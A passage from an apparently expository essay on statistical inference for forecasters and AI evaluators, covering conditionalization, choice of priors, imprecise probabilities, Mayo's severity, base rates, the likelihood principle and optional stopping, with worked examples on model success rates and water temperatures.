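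She has spent $58. If there is no release, she collects $50. If there is one, she collects $10, and the bookmaker buys back the $100 ticket for $40, her new price for it. She receives $50 either way and loses $8.

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker's strategy works only because she fixed her plan beforehand. If she changes her mind on the day, the bookmaker cannot know which tickets to sell her. The bets therefore give her a reason to avoid planned departures from conditionalization, but not unplanned ones.

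Accuracy arguments go a little further. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that a forecaster who measures accuracy with a proper scoring rule will expect conditionalization to be the most accurate plan. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew apply similar reasoning after the evidence has arrived. The forecaster uses her old probabilities to compare possible new ones, but counts only the cases in which the release happened. By squared error on the claim about a record, she expects a penalty of 0.25 if she adopts 50% and 0.26 if she adopts 40%. This assumes that she should still trust her old probabilities. If the release makes her realise she had overlooked something important, she may have good reason to abandon them.

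Conditionalization also assumes that the forecaster learns something for certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for when she doesn't. Suppose a record is impossible without a release, and a rumour raises her probability of a release from 80% to 90%. She keeps her probability of a record given a release at 50%, so her probability of a record rises from 40% to 45%.

### Rules for choosing a prior

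To conditionalize, a forecaster needs prior probabilities. The oldest rule for choosing them is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. For a quantity on a continuous scale, the result depends on how the forecaster describes the quantity. Suppose she knows only that some measure of AI capability doubles every 3 to 12 months, and wants the probability that it doubles in less than 6. If she spreads her probability evenly over the doubling time, the answer is 1/3. The same range can be described as 1 to 4 doublings a year, and if she spreads her probability evenly over that rate, the answer is 2/3. An even spread over the logarithm of either quantity gives 1/2. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, discusses the best-known puzzle of this kind, van Fraassen's factory that makes cubic boxes of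 unknown size, where the answer depends on whether one spreads probability evenly over length or volume.

Pettigrew has defended indifference as a form of caution, because equal probabilities minimise the worst-case penalty. With two possibilities, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a squared-error penalty of 0.50 whatever happens, while 0.6 and 0.4 risk a penalty of 0.72. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who cared only about the worst case would also choose a certain £2 over a gamble that pays either £1 or £1 million. The defence also assumes a fixed list of possibilities, so it doesn't help forecasters choose between months and doublings per year.

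Jaynes extended indifference to cases in which a person knows something. His principle of maximum entropy selects, from all the distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the largest value of

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

a quantity that grows as the probabilities become more even. With no facts to fit, the result is an equal probability for each possibility. If a person knows only that a die averages 4.5 over many rolls, instead of the usual 3.5, the principle gives the six faces probabilities of 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. The method works well when the evidence really does consist of an exact average. Forecasters seldom have such evidence, and for continuous quantities the answer again depends on the choice of scale.

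The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a rule that avoids this dependence. The prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the planned experiment can distinguish a value from its close neighbours. For a success rate θ tested on a fixed number of tasks, the prior is proportional to

1 / √(θ(1 − θ)),

which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After 14 successes in 20 tasks, the expected rate is 0.690, compared with 0.682 under a uniform prior. In the doubling problem, suppose the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measurements and assumes normal errors of constant size. Jeffreys's rule then spreads the prior evenly over doublings per year, and the answer is 2/3 even if she does all her work in months. The drawback is that the prior depends on the design of the experiment. An evaluator who planned to stop at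 the sixth failure, rather than after 20 tasks, would get a different prior for the same model, although her plans tell her nothing about how good the model is.

Formal rules like these are most useful when a forecaster knows very little. When she knows of similar cases, she can base her prior on how often each outcome occurred in them, provided she can defend her choice of reference class. De Finetti and Savage accepted any coherent prior as a matter of personal judgement. Their approach lets an expert use knowledge that fits no formula, but readers cannot easily check her reasons, and she may be tempted to choose the prior after seeing which conclusion it supports. She can reduce both problems by writing the prior down before the test and also reporting the results under several other priors.

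### Two priors and the same score

Suppose the model that solved 14 of 20 tasks comes from a developer whose earlier models solved 30% of such tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two evaluators could defensibly choose different priors. One expects the new model to resemble the earlier ones, so she uses the Beta(6, 14) distribution, which has the same mean and standard deviation. The other thinks the developer has changed its methods so much that the record is irrelevant, so he uses the uniform prior.

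Beta priors make the calculation easy because they act like earlier results. Her prior is equivalent to adding 6 successes and 14 failures to the data, while his adds one of each. After 14 successes and 6 failures, her posterior is Beta(20, 20), which is symmetric around one half. She therefore gives a probability of 0.50 to a rate above 50%, while he gives it 0.96. The table shows how their conclusions would change if the model kept solving 70% of its tasks.

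| Tasks solved | Uniform prior: expected rate | Uniform prior: probability that the rate exceeds 50% | Record-based prior: expected rate | Record-based prior: probability that the rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none attempted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 35 of 50 | 0.69 | over 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | over 0.99 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
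| 700 of 1,000 | 0.70 | over 0.99 | 0.69 | over 0.99 |

Her prior has as much weight as the data when there are 20 tasks, but only a fiftieth as much when there are 1,000, so the choice between the priors then barely matters. The evaluators need much less data to agree on which side of the threshold the rate falls than to agree on the rate itself.

On some questions, people who start with different priors do not come to agree as they gather more data. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains a prior that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932 for generalisations such as "all ravens are black". It gives the generalisation a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over all possible proportions of black ravens. After n ravens, all of them black, the probability of the generalisation is (n + 1)/(n + 2). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011)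 calculates that this reaches about 99% after 100 ravens. Under a plain uniform prior, the probability stays at zero however many black ravens are seen, because that prior gives zero probability to any single exact proportion and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability from zero.

Under either prior, the probability that the next raven is black is over 99%. But the probability that the next 1,000 ravens are all black is 99% under Haldane's prior and 9% under the uniform one. A single white raven would refute the generalisation, and the two posteriors would be identical from then on. Until one appears, people with these priors will disagree about whether all ravens are black.

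### Hypotheses nobody has listed

A similar difficulty arises when the true explanation is missing from the forecaster's list. Suppose that, before testing a new model, an evaluator assigns a probability of 0.6 to the model having learned the relevant skill normally, 0.3 to it having seen the test questions in training, and 0.1 to "something else". The model scores 80%. She judges that such a score had a probability of 0.05 if the model learned normally and 0.20 if it had seen the questions.

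To apply Bayes' theorem, she also needs the probability of the score under "something else". She cannot calculate it, because it is an average over hypotheses she has not formulated. If it is 0, her posterior probability that the model saw the questions is 0.67. If it is 1, that posterior probability is 0.32, and "something else" becomes the most probable explanation at 0.53. She therefore cannot say how probable either listed hypothesis is, but she can say which of the two is more probable. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the score's probabilities under the two listed hypotheses, is 4 in favour of the model having seen the questions. It turns prior odds of 1 to 2 into posterior odds of 2 to 1, whatever the missing probability is.

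One Bayesian response is to make the reserved probability explicit and argue about its size. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for a theory in particle physics. For each piece of evidence that seems to favour the theory, the model includes a hypothesis that some other explanation, possibly one nobody has thought of, accounts for that evidence. The imaginary physicists in the model differ only in the prior probabilities they give to these alternatives. Defining an alternative as whatever would explain the evidence makes its likelihood easier to assign, but leaves most of the uncertainty in its prior. This approach makes clear where optimists and pessimists disagree, although it cannot determine who is right.

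A long, unsuccessful search for alternatives might justify a smaller reserve. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave a Bayesian proof in 2015 that such a failure can support a theory. But *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) acknowledges that scientists may simply not have been diligent or clever enough to find the alternatives. It argues that the failed search is significant evidence only when combined with other evidence, such as the later success of similar theories in the same field. An evaluator who has spent an afternoon thinking about why a score might be high has neither a long search nor such a record to rely on.

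Another response is to check whether the data fit the assumptions of the statistical model. If the 20 tasks are independent and equally hard, as the evaluator assumed, all 38,760 possible orders of 14 successes and 6 failures are equally likely, whatever the success rate. If all six failures came at the end, the evaluator should suspect that these assumptions are wrong. Perhaps the tasks became harder, or the model being tested ran out of its computing budget. She can notice the pattern without having listed these possibilities beforehand.

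Such a check is useful, but it departs from strict Bayesian updating. Much like a significance test, it measures how improbable a pattern is under one hypothesis and produces no posterior probability for the alternatives. When the evaluator then adds "the computing budget ran out" to her list, she must choose a prior for that explanation after seeing the data that suggested it. She can easily count the same evidence twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood. Testing the new explanation on fresh tasks avoids this but requires another experiment.

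A forecaster can also use a set of priors instead of a single one. She updates each prior by conditionalization and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes. With the two priors in the table, the probability of a success rate above 50% initially ranges from 0.03 to 0.50. It ranges from 0.50 to 0.96 after 14 successes in 20 tasks, and the lower end rises to 0.93 after 35 successes in 50. The range shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior. It does not cover unlisted hypotheses, because both priors assume the same model of independent tasks. To include "something else", she would have to let its likelihood vary as well, which gives the range from 0.32 to 0.67 in the test-question example.

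Sets of priors can also behave strangely when new information arrives. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, so the probability of heads is 0.5, and X is an unrelated claim with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. An informant who knows both the result and whether X is true then says whether they match, meaning either heads with X true or tails with X false. If they match, heads is as probable as X, so its probability now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't match, heads is as probable as not-X, which gives the same range. The forecaster therefore knows in advance that either message will widen her range for heads, an effect philosophers call dilation. Defenders of sets can fairly reply that the message ties the coin to a claim about which she knows very little, but it is still awkward that she might reasonably prefer not to hear it.

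A set of priors that is too broad prevents learning altogether. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this problem. If the set contains every Beta prior, the probability that the model solves its next task can be anything between 0 and 1. This is still true after 14 successes in 20 tasks, because some priors in the set carry so much weight that 20 results hardly change them. Bradley argues that a large class of sets avoids this inertia. For instance, if the evaluator admits only priors that carry as much weight as two earlier tasks, her range for the next task narrows to between 0.64 and 0.73 after the same 20 results. If she allowed priors with the weight of 20 tasks, the range would be 0.35 to 0.85, so her conclusion still depends on a choice she must make before seeing any data.

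## Significance tests, p-values and severity

Every posterior depends on a prior, and for many questions nobody has a good one. Neyman first looked for a Bayesian account of testing. According to Mayo's *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics* (2024), Neyman and Pearson turned to other methods because statisticians rarely know a frequency that could serve as a prior. They developed tests whose guarantees hold whatever the true value is.

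### The parts of a test

In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo explains her account with an invented plant that discharges cooling water. When the cooling system works, the water has a mean temperature of about 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A mean of 153 would be an emergency for the surrounding ecosystem. After an accident, engineers take 100 readings at random times to find out whether the mean has risen. Single readings have a known standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the 100 readings average 152.

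The tested hypothesis, H₀, is that the true mean is 150 or less. The alternative, H₁, is that it is above 150, so every possible mean temperature falls under one or the other.

The test statistic measures how far the data depart from H₀ in the direction that matters:

d = (sample mean − 150) / standard error.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the sample mean over repeated samples. Here it is 10/√100, or 1 degree, so d is 2.

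The sampling distribution gives the probability of each value of the statistic over hypothetical repetitions of the experiment. If the true mean is μ, the sample mean is normally distributed around μ with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The engineers can use this distribution for any μ without assigning a probability to that value. If μ = 150, d is 2 or more in 2.3% of repetitions, so the p-value is 0.023.

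The p-value covers all results at least as extreme as the one observed because a single exact result is often improbable even when the hypothesis is true. If a model has a true success rate of 50%, its most likely score on 1,000 tasks is 500, and even that has a probability of only 2.5%. An evaluator who rejected the hypothesis whenever the exact score had a probability below 5% would reject it whatever the score.

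### Error rates and power

In a Neyman–Pearson test, the engineers fix a cut-off in advance. Suppose they will reject H₀ if the sample mean is 152 or more. They make a type 1 error if they reject H₀ when it is true, which happens at most 2.3% of the time. They make a type 2 error if they fail to reject H₀ when it is false. The probability of a type 2 error depends on the true mean, so testers usually state the power, which is the probability of rejecting H₀, for particular values of that mean. Here the engineers will reject H₀ 16% of the time if the true mean is 151 and 84% of the time if it is 153.

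Lowering the cut-off to 151 would raise the power at 153 to 98% but also raise the type 1 error rate to 16%. To improve both, the engineers need more data. With 400 readings, the standard error is half a degree, and a cut-off of 151 gives a type 1 error rate of 2.3% and a power at 153 of over 99.9%.

The evaluator with 20 tasks has a weak test. To keep the type 1 error rate below 5%, she has to require at least 15 successes, which a model with a true rate of 50% reaches 2.1% of the time. A model with a true rate of 70% reaches that cut-off only 42% of the time, so she will miss more than half of these models. With 100 tasks and a cut-off of 59, her power against a rate of 70% would be about 99%.

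Neyman and Pearson also proved that, when there are just two exact hypotheses, the most powerful test with a given type 1 error rate rejects H₀ when the likelihood ratio in favour of the alternative is large enough. For a success rate of 70% against 50%, each extra success in 20 tasks multiplies this ratio by 7/3, so the most powerful test rejects H₀ for high scores. The ratio also rises with the score for every other rate above 50%, so the same test is most powerful against all of them. A Bayesian would call this ratio the Bayes factor between the two rates and treat its size as the evidence. Neyman and Pearson used it only to decide which results should lead to rejection, and then calculated how often such results occur.

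A p-value is the error rate of a test whose cut-off is the observed result. Mayo points out that Neyman's student Erich Lehmann advised testers to report the p-value routinely, along with any decision to accept or reject the hypothesis, because it gives an idea of how strongly the data contradict the hypothesis.

### Severity

Error rates describe a rule before anyone has used it. The engineers now have a result, and "reject H₀" would have been the verdict whether the mean was 152 or 160. They also want to know how hot the water is. Mayo's severity requirement is meant to answer questions of this kind. Data support a claim only if

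1. the data agree with the claim, and
2. the test would probably have produced a worse fit with the claim if the claim were false.

Many people share the intuition behind this but have not agreed on how to make it precise. A call for papers for the journal *Synthese* (PhilEvents, *CFP*, deadline December 2026) describes the problem as unsolved. Mayo proposes calculating the second part from the sampling distribution.

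Take the claim that the mean is above 151. A sample mean of 152 agrees with it, and a lower sample mean would have fitted it less well. If the claim is false, the true mean is 151 or less. The probability of a sample mean below 152 is then smallest when the true mean is exactly 151, so Mayo uses that value and gets 0.84. In general, the severity of the claim that the mean is above μ₁ is

SEV(μ > μ₁) = Φ((sample mean − μ₁) / standard error),

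where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z.

| Value | Severity of "the mean is above this value" | Power of the test if the mean equals this value |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 151 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 152 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 153 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 154 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The engineers have good evidence that the water is above 150 and fairly good evidence that it is above 151. They have poor evidence that it is above 153, because water at exactly 153 would give a sample mean higher than 152 in 84% of cases. Mayo wants every report to name at least one claim that the data do not support, and suggests the claim that the true mean is above the observed mean, which always has a severity of 0.5 in this test.

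The last two columns add up to 1 because the result fell exactly on the cut-off. Mayo concludes from this, in *Response to Ben Recht's post*, that if a test has high power against some value, a barely significant result is poor evidence that the truth exceeds that value. This surprises people who put more trust in positive results from a powerful test. Suppose the engineers took 10,000 readings, which would reduce the standard error to 0.1 degrees and let the test detect a rise too small to matter. If they found a mean of 150.2, the p-value would again be 0.023, but the severity of "above 151" would be practically zero.

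For the model that solved 14 of 20 tasks, the same calculation gives a severity of 0.94 for the claim that its success rate is above 50%. The severity falls to 0.75 for a rate above 60% and 0.39 for a rate above 70%.

### Results that are not significant

Suppose that the 100 readings average 151. The p-value is 0.16, so the engineers do not reject H₀. This does not justify concluding that the water is at 150 or below, since that claim has a severity of only 0.16. However, the claim that the mean is below 153 has a severity of 0.98, because if the mean were 153, the sample mean would almost always have been above 151. The engineers therefore have good evidence that there is no emergency, but not that the cooling system is working normally.

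The power of the test at 153 is 0.84, which understates this evidence. Power depends on the cut-off of 152, so it would be the same whether the sample mean was 151 or 151.9. Severity takes the actual sample mean into account, and at 151.9 the severity of "below 153" would be only 0.86.

A large p-value can also come from a test that had little chance of detecting a real difference. With 4 readings, the standard error is 5 degrees, and a mean of 151 has a p-value of 0.42. The data look even more consistent with 150 than before, but the severity of "below 153" has fallen to 0.66. An evaluator who infers from a low score that a model lacks some ability should likewise worry that the test had little chance of detecting it.

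### Auditing a test

Mayo regards a severity figure as only an indication until someone has audited the test by checking whether the statistical model's assumptions hold. If the engineers had taken their 100 readings in ten batches of ten, and the readings within each batch were nearly identical, they would have only about 10 independent readings. The standard error would be 3.2 degrees instead of 1, the p-value would be 0.26, and the severity of "above 151" would fall from 0.84 to 0.62. George Box, himself a Bayesian, argued that such checks need significance tests to justify them formally. An evaluator uses the same reasoning when they become suspicious because all six failures came at the end of a run of 20 tasks.

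The auditor also checks whether anyone chose the data or the hypothesis after seeing the results. If the plant has ten outlets, all at 150, the hottest of ten samples will average 152 or more about 21% of the time.

Even after these checks, a significant result supports only the statistical claim. Water above 150 doesn't show that the cooling system leaked, because hot weather might have the same effect. Mayo agrees with the statistician Philip Stark that the most serious problem is testing statistical hypotheses that have no connection with the scientific ones. One of her examples is research on whether unscrambling words about soap makes people less judgmental about moral dilemmas. A small p-value there would show that two groups gave different ratings, but it would hardly show that feeling clean changes moral judgment.

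### Base rates

Critics object that error rates do not reveal how many positive results are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. With 80% power they get positive results for 80 of the true ideas. At a 5% significance level they also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 45 of the 125 positive results are false, or 36%. In general, if α is the significance level and π the share of ideas that are true,

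share of positives that are false = α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + power × π).

The share of positives that are false would be 86% if only 1% of the ideas were true, and 6% if half were true. The researchers cannot tell from their p-values which of these situations they are in.

The arithmetic is correct. A 5% significance level means that no more than 5% of false ideas should give positive results, and 45 is 5% of 900. It does not mean that 5% of positive results are false, and here 36% are. An error statistician can accept the 36% as a legitimate probability because the prior here is a real frequency, and Mayo allows such priors in the special cases where they exist. But the 36% describes the pool of ideas. For a single idea, such as a new drug, the reference class problem returns, because the share of successes depends on which earlier drugs one counts.

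The calculation also treats all positive results alike. If the tests are one-sided with normal errors and the true effects are equal in size, about 77% of ideas with a p-value very close to 0.05 are false, compared with about 8% of those with a p-value very close to 0.001. The false share among borderline results is therefore much higher than the 36% average for all positives. Fisher had warned from the start against relying on an isolated significant result. He considered a phenomenon experimentally demonstrable only when researchers knew how to run an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result. If the researchers retest their 125 positives with new data, about 64 true ideas and 2 false ones will pass again, and the false share will drop to about 3%.

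None of this helps a person who has one positive result and must decide today whether to act on it. She needs the base rate and should use it if records allow her to estimate it. Mayo is right to distinguish a probable claim from a well-tested one, but a decision-maker may reasonably want to know both how probable a claim is and how well it has been tested.

### Default values and risky hypotheses

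Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) make a different criticism in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They think Mayo's formula leaves out things that matter to a severe test, including the normal state of affairs. Suppose the water is normally at 100 degrees instead of 150, and the engineers again find a mean of 152. The severity of "above 153" is still 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues find this unacceptable, because water 52 degrees above normal and one degree short of an emergency clearly calls for countermeasures.

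Mayo replies that the normal value does not disappear, because it is part of the test statistic. This is beside the point, since the severity of "above 153" is the same in both cases. Her better reply is that the severity should be the same. Anyone who concluded from a sample mean of 152 that the water had reached 153 would be following a method that is wrong 84% of the time. The value 153 fits the data better than 100 does, by a factor with more than 500 digits, but 151 fits better than 100 by the same factor, so the comparison with 100 cannot show that the water is at 153 rather than 151. Mayo would also suspect that the thermometer was faulty. The engineers may well need to act at 152, but that depends on the consequences of waiting, and she treats the choice of action as a separate question.

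Mayo calls this mistake non-exhaustive contrastivism. It consists of taking data as good evidence for a hypothesis because they fit it much better than one rival, when the two hypotheses do not cover all the possibilities. In another example, which she takes from van Dongen and colleagues, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the Bayes factor in favour of "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite. Yet one white swan does almost nothing to rule out the other percentages. Van Dongen and colleagues use the example to argue that the strength of a test depends on the alternative, and they also say that one white swan is uninformative if the alternative is "fewer than 80%".

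A Bayesian can avoid the problem by making the alternative exhaustive, which requires a prior over all the other percentages. If the prior gives them equal weight, the white swan has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.5 under the alternative, so the Bayes factor is only 1.8. Mayo acknowledges that her criticism applies to Bayes factor tests, not to Bayesian inference in general.

Van Dongen and colleagues also complain that severity does not reward a hypothesis for making risky predictions. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one weather theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to place three rainy days in a 30-day month, so a success for the second theory is far more impressive.

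They illustrate the advantage with an invented trial of two treatments for traumatic stress. The vague hypothesis is that treatment A succeeds less than half the time and treatment B more than half. The specific hypothesis is that A succeeds between 20% and 30% of the time and B between 70% and 80%. Suppose A succeeds for 5 of 20 patients and B for 15 of 20. Compared with a model that treats all success rates as equally probable, the Bayes factor is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and 3.9 for the vague one. With the same proportions of success but only 4 patients per treatment, the specific hypothesis still has a Bayes factor of 4.4. If the specific hypothesis's predictions fail, its Bayes factor soon drops towards zero.

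On a scale adapted from Jeffreys, a Bayes factor of 16.5 is "strong" evidence and one of 3.9 is "moderate". But the uniform prior gives the specific hypothesis a probability of only 1% before the trial, and a Bayes factor of 16.5 raises it to only 16.5%. The vague hypothesis goes from 25% to 97%. So under this prior the specific hypothesis is probably false despite the strong evidence for it, while the vague one is almost certainly true. If a well-supported theory had predicted the narrow ranges, they would deserve a higher prior. The example still supports Mayo's worry that a large Bayes factor can make a hypothesis look better established than it is. By her measure, the claim that A's success rate is below 30% has a severity of only 0.58.

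Mayo answers the complaint about risk by saying that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test. A claim that passes a severe test was at risk, because it would probably have failed if it were false. Both sides appeal to the eclipse observations of 1919, which tested Einstein's theory of gravity. Van Dongen and colleagues treat them as a model case of two theories with sharply different predictions. Mayo describes a slower process, in which astronomers first asked whether starlight bent by more than the 0.87 arcseconds expected on Newton's theory, and then refuted one by one the proposals that would have saved that theory. Some of those proposals fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Astronomers had no stringent estimate of the bending until they used radio signals from quasars in the 1960s. On Mayo's account, the 1919 evidence against Newton's theory was therefore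 not a severe test of Einstein's theory as a whole.

Van Dongen and colleagues keep severity but treat it as a property of an experiment's design. They propose that data are evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold and the experiment had a low probability of producing misleading evidence for the claim if its competitor were true. Researchers can calculate such probabilities before they collect data. For example, if the true effect is moderate, an experiment with two groups of 36 people has a 9.6% probability of producing misleading evidence for "no effect" and a 55% probability of an inconclusive result. With groups of 190, the probability of misleading evidence falls to 0.2%.

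This is sensible planning, and it is close to what Neyman and Pearson recommended. Mayo makes two objections to calling it severity. First, the competitor may be only one of many ways in which the claim could be false, so a low error rate under that competitor guarantees little about the others. Second, van Dongen and colleagues accept that once the data are in, the Bayes factor is the same however severe the test was, so Mayo argues that they cannot consistently make the strength of the evidence depend on the design as well. The second objection is hard to answer. Suppose two experiments produce the same Bayes factor, but only one had a low risk of misleading evidence. Van Dongen and colleagues would count only that one as evidence, although the principle behind Bayes factors implies that the two results are equivalent.

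### Severity and a flat prior

In the water example, severity has the same value as the Bayesian posterior probability the engineers would get from a flat prior, which gives every temperature the same density. Their posterior would be a normal curve centred on 152 with a standard deviation of 1 degree. It would give a probability of 0.84 to a mean above 151, 0.50 to a mean above 152 and 0.16 to a mean above 153. A sceptic may therefore suspect that severity is just a posterior probability.

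Severity is the probability of a sample mean below 152 if the true mean is 151, whereas the posterior is the probability that the true mean is above 151, given the data. The two numbers differ once the engineers have an informative prior. If their records suggest that the mean is normally distributed around 150 with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the posterior probability of a mean above 151 is 0.50, while the severity is still 0.84.

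It is also doubtful whether a flat prior produces a degree of belief. It gives temperatures from 1,150 to 1,151 degrees as much weight as those from 150 to 151, and no engineer believes the two ranges are equally likely. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, argue that posterior probabilities lose their meaning as degrees of belief when the prior is artificial. On this view, the 0.84 that a Bayesian obtains from a flat prior still needs an interpretation, and severity provides one. A Bayesian can reply that a flat prior is a fair approximation here, because any prior that is nearly flat between about 148 and 156 gives almost the same posterior.

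Cella and Martin object more generally to using probabilities to measure support. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so weak support for the claim implies strong support for the negation, even when the data provide little evidence about either. They describe severity as free of this constraint, which is true for the 20 tasks but not for the water example, where Mayo herself notes that the severity of "151 or less" is 1 minus the severity of "above 151". After 14 successes in the 20 tasks, the claim that the success rate is above 70% has a severity of 0.39, and the claim that it is below 70% has a severity of 0.42. The remaining 0.19 is the probability of scoring exactly 14 if the success rate is 70%. It counts toward neither severity because a score of 14 fits neither claim worse than the actual result did.

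They prefer a measure that gives each claim two numbers, one for how far the data support it and one for how plausible it remains. For the water, "above 151" has support of 0.68 and "151 or less" has zero. Both "above 152" and "152 or less" have zero support, and both are fully plausible. This expresses a lack of evidence more clearly than a severity of 0.5 for each, but the engineers have to report twice as many numbers.

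Whether severity matches the flat-prior posterior also depends on how the engineers obtained their readings. If they sampled ten outlets and reported only the hottest, the severity of "above 150" for that outlet would fall from 0.98 to 0.79, but with a separate flat prior for each outlet, the posterior probability would still be 0.98.

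## When the same data lead to different conclusions

With a flat prior, the posterior for the hottest outlet is the same whether that outlet was chosen in advance or found by searching all ten. Bayes' theorem uses the data only through the likelihood, and searching the other nine outlets does not change the likelihood of this outlet's readings.

Statisticians call the general rule the likelihood principle. Under this principle, results from two experiments on the same unknown quantity are equivalent evidence about it if the likelihood of one result is the same constant multiple of the other's for every value of the quantity. This follows from Bayes' theorem because the constant multiplies both P(D | H) and P(D), so it cancels. A Bayesian who starts with the same prior therefore reaches the same posterior from either result.

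### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. Let θ be the probability of heads. If she planned 12 tosses, her result had a probability of 220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3. If she planned to stop at the third tail, the last toss had to be a tail, so only 55 orders were possible and the probability was 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3.

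The p-value depends on which plan she had. If she planned 12 tosses, the results at least as extreme as hers are those with 9 or more heads, which a fair coin produces with probability 299/4,096, or 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third tail, they are those that take 12 or more tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses include no more than 2 tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033, for a fair coin. At the 5% level, she rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair under the second plan but not the first.

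The factors 220 and 55 cancel from every likelihood ratio, so whichever plan she had, her result is 4.8 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as with a fair coin. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the coin favours heads is 0.95 with either plan.

Not every Bayesian method obeys the likelihood principle. Jeffreys's prior depends on when she planned to stop tossing, so the expected rate of heads is 0.73 if she planned 12 tosses and 0.76 if she planned to stop at the third tail. Bayesians who use such priors accept some violations of the principle, while those who follow Savage and use personal priors do not need to.

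### Birnbaum's argument

Error statisticians can reject an argument that depends on Bayes' theorem because they don't accept the priors it requires. But in 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle without using priors, from two principles that many error statisticians accepted.

A statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. For example, the number of heads in 12 planned tosses is sufficient because the order of the tosses adds nothing. The sufficiency principle treats results with the same value of a sufficient statistic as equivalent.

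The other principle is conditionality, which David Cox illustrated in 1958 with two measuring instruments. Suppose a coin toss selects either a precise instrument, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, or an imprecise one, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1,000. The imprecise one is selected and gives a reading of 2,000. For the hypothesis that the true value is zero, the p-value based on this instrument alone is 0.046. Averaging over both instruments would halve it to 0.023, because the precise instrument would almost never give a reading that far from zero. Under the conditionality principle, the researcher should report 0.046, because she knows which instrument she used.

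Birnbaum's proof combines these principles in a larger experiment, where a toss of another coin decides whether to plan 12 tosses or to stop at the third tail. A result of 9 heads and 3 tails has proportional likelihoods under the two plans, so a statistic that omits the plan is sufficient, and the result is equivalent under either plan. By conditionality, the result under each plan is also equivalent to the same result in an experiment that used only that plan. The results of the two separate experiments must then be equivalent, so 0.073 and 0.033 cannot both be correct measures of the evidence.

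Mayo (2013) objects in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* that nobody can apply both steps to the same result. In the larger experiment, both results have the average p-value, 0.053. Cox's principle requires the researcher to discard that average and use the p-value for the plan she followed. The steps agree only if the two plans had the same p-value to begin with, which is what Birnbaum was trying to prove.

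Dawid (2014), in his *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Mayo has confused Cox's principle with Birnbaum's. Birnbaum's principle holds that the two results have the same evidential meaning, not that one calculation should replace the other, and with that premise the proof is valid. Dawid agrees with Mayo that the likelihood principle does not follow from sufficiency and Cox's principle.

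Dawid is right about the logic, but this concession lets error statisticians avoid the conclusion. They can accept Cox's version, which the example of the two instruments supports, without accepting Birnbaum's stronger one. Dawid considers it ad hoc to restrict the principles for this purpose. Birnbaum later regretted his formulation, which he said had led to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He abandoned the likelihood principle because it gave researchers no way to control the probability of a mistaken interpretation.

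### Stopping when the result looks good

The choice matters most when a researcher keeps collecting data until the result is significant, which is called optional stopping. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models after every batch of questions and stops as soon as the two-sided p-value falls below 0.05. Each test is another chance for a false rejection. Mayo illustrates this with a table that Aris Spanos calculated for a test of whether a normal mean is zero. With batches of equal size, the probabilities of a false rejection are roughly as follows.

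| Number of looks | Probability of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |

If the evaluator keeps testing until the result is significant, the probability of a false rejection is 1. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sample mean's distance from zero, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. This can take a very long time, since 47% of evaluators would still have no significant result after 1,000 looks.

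Bayesians reply that the experimenter's intentions are not evidence. *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* quotes Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, who wrote in 1963 that it is entirely appropriate to collect data until a point is proven or the researcher runs out of patience. Suppose two colleagues toss the coin together and get 9 heads and 3 tails. One planned to make 12 tosses and the other planned to stop at the third tail, but they never discussed it. It seems odd that the evidence about the coin should depend on whose plan counted.

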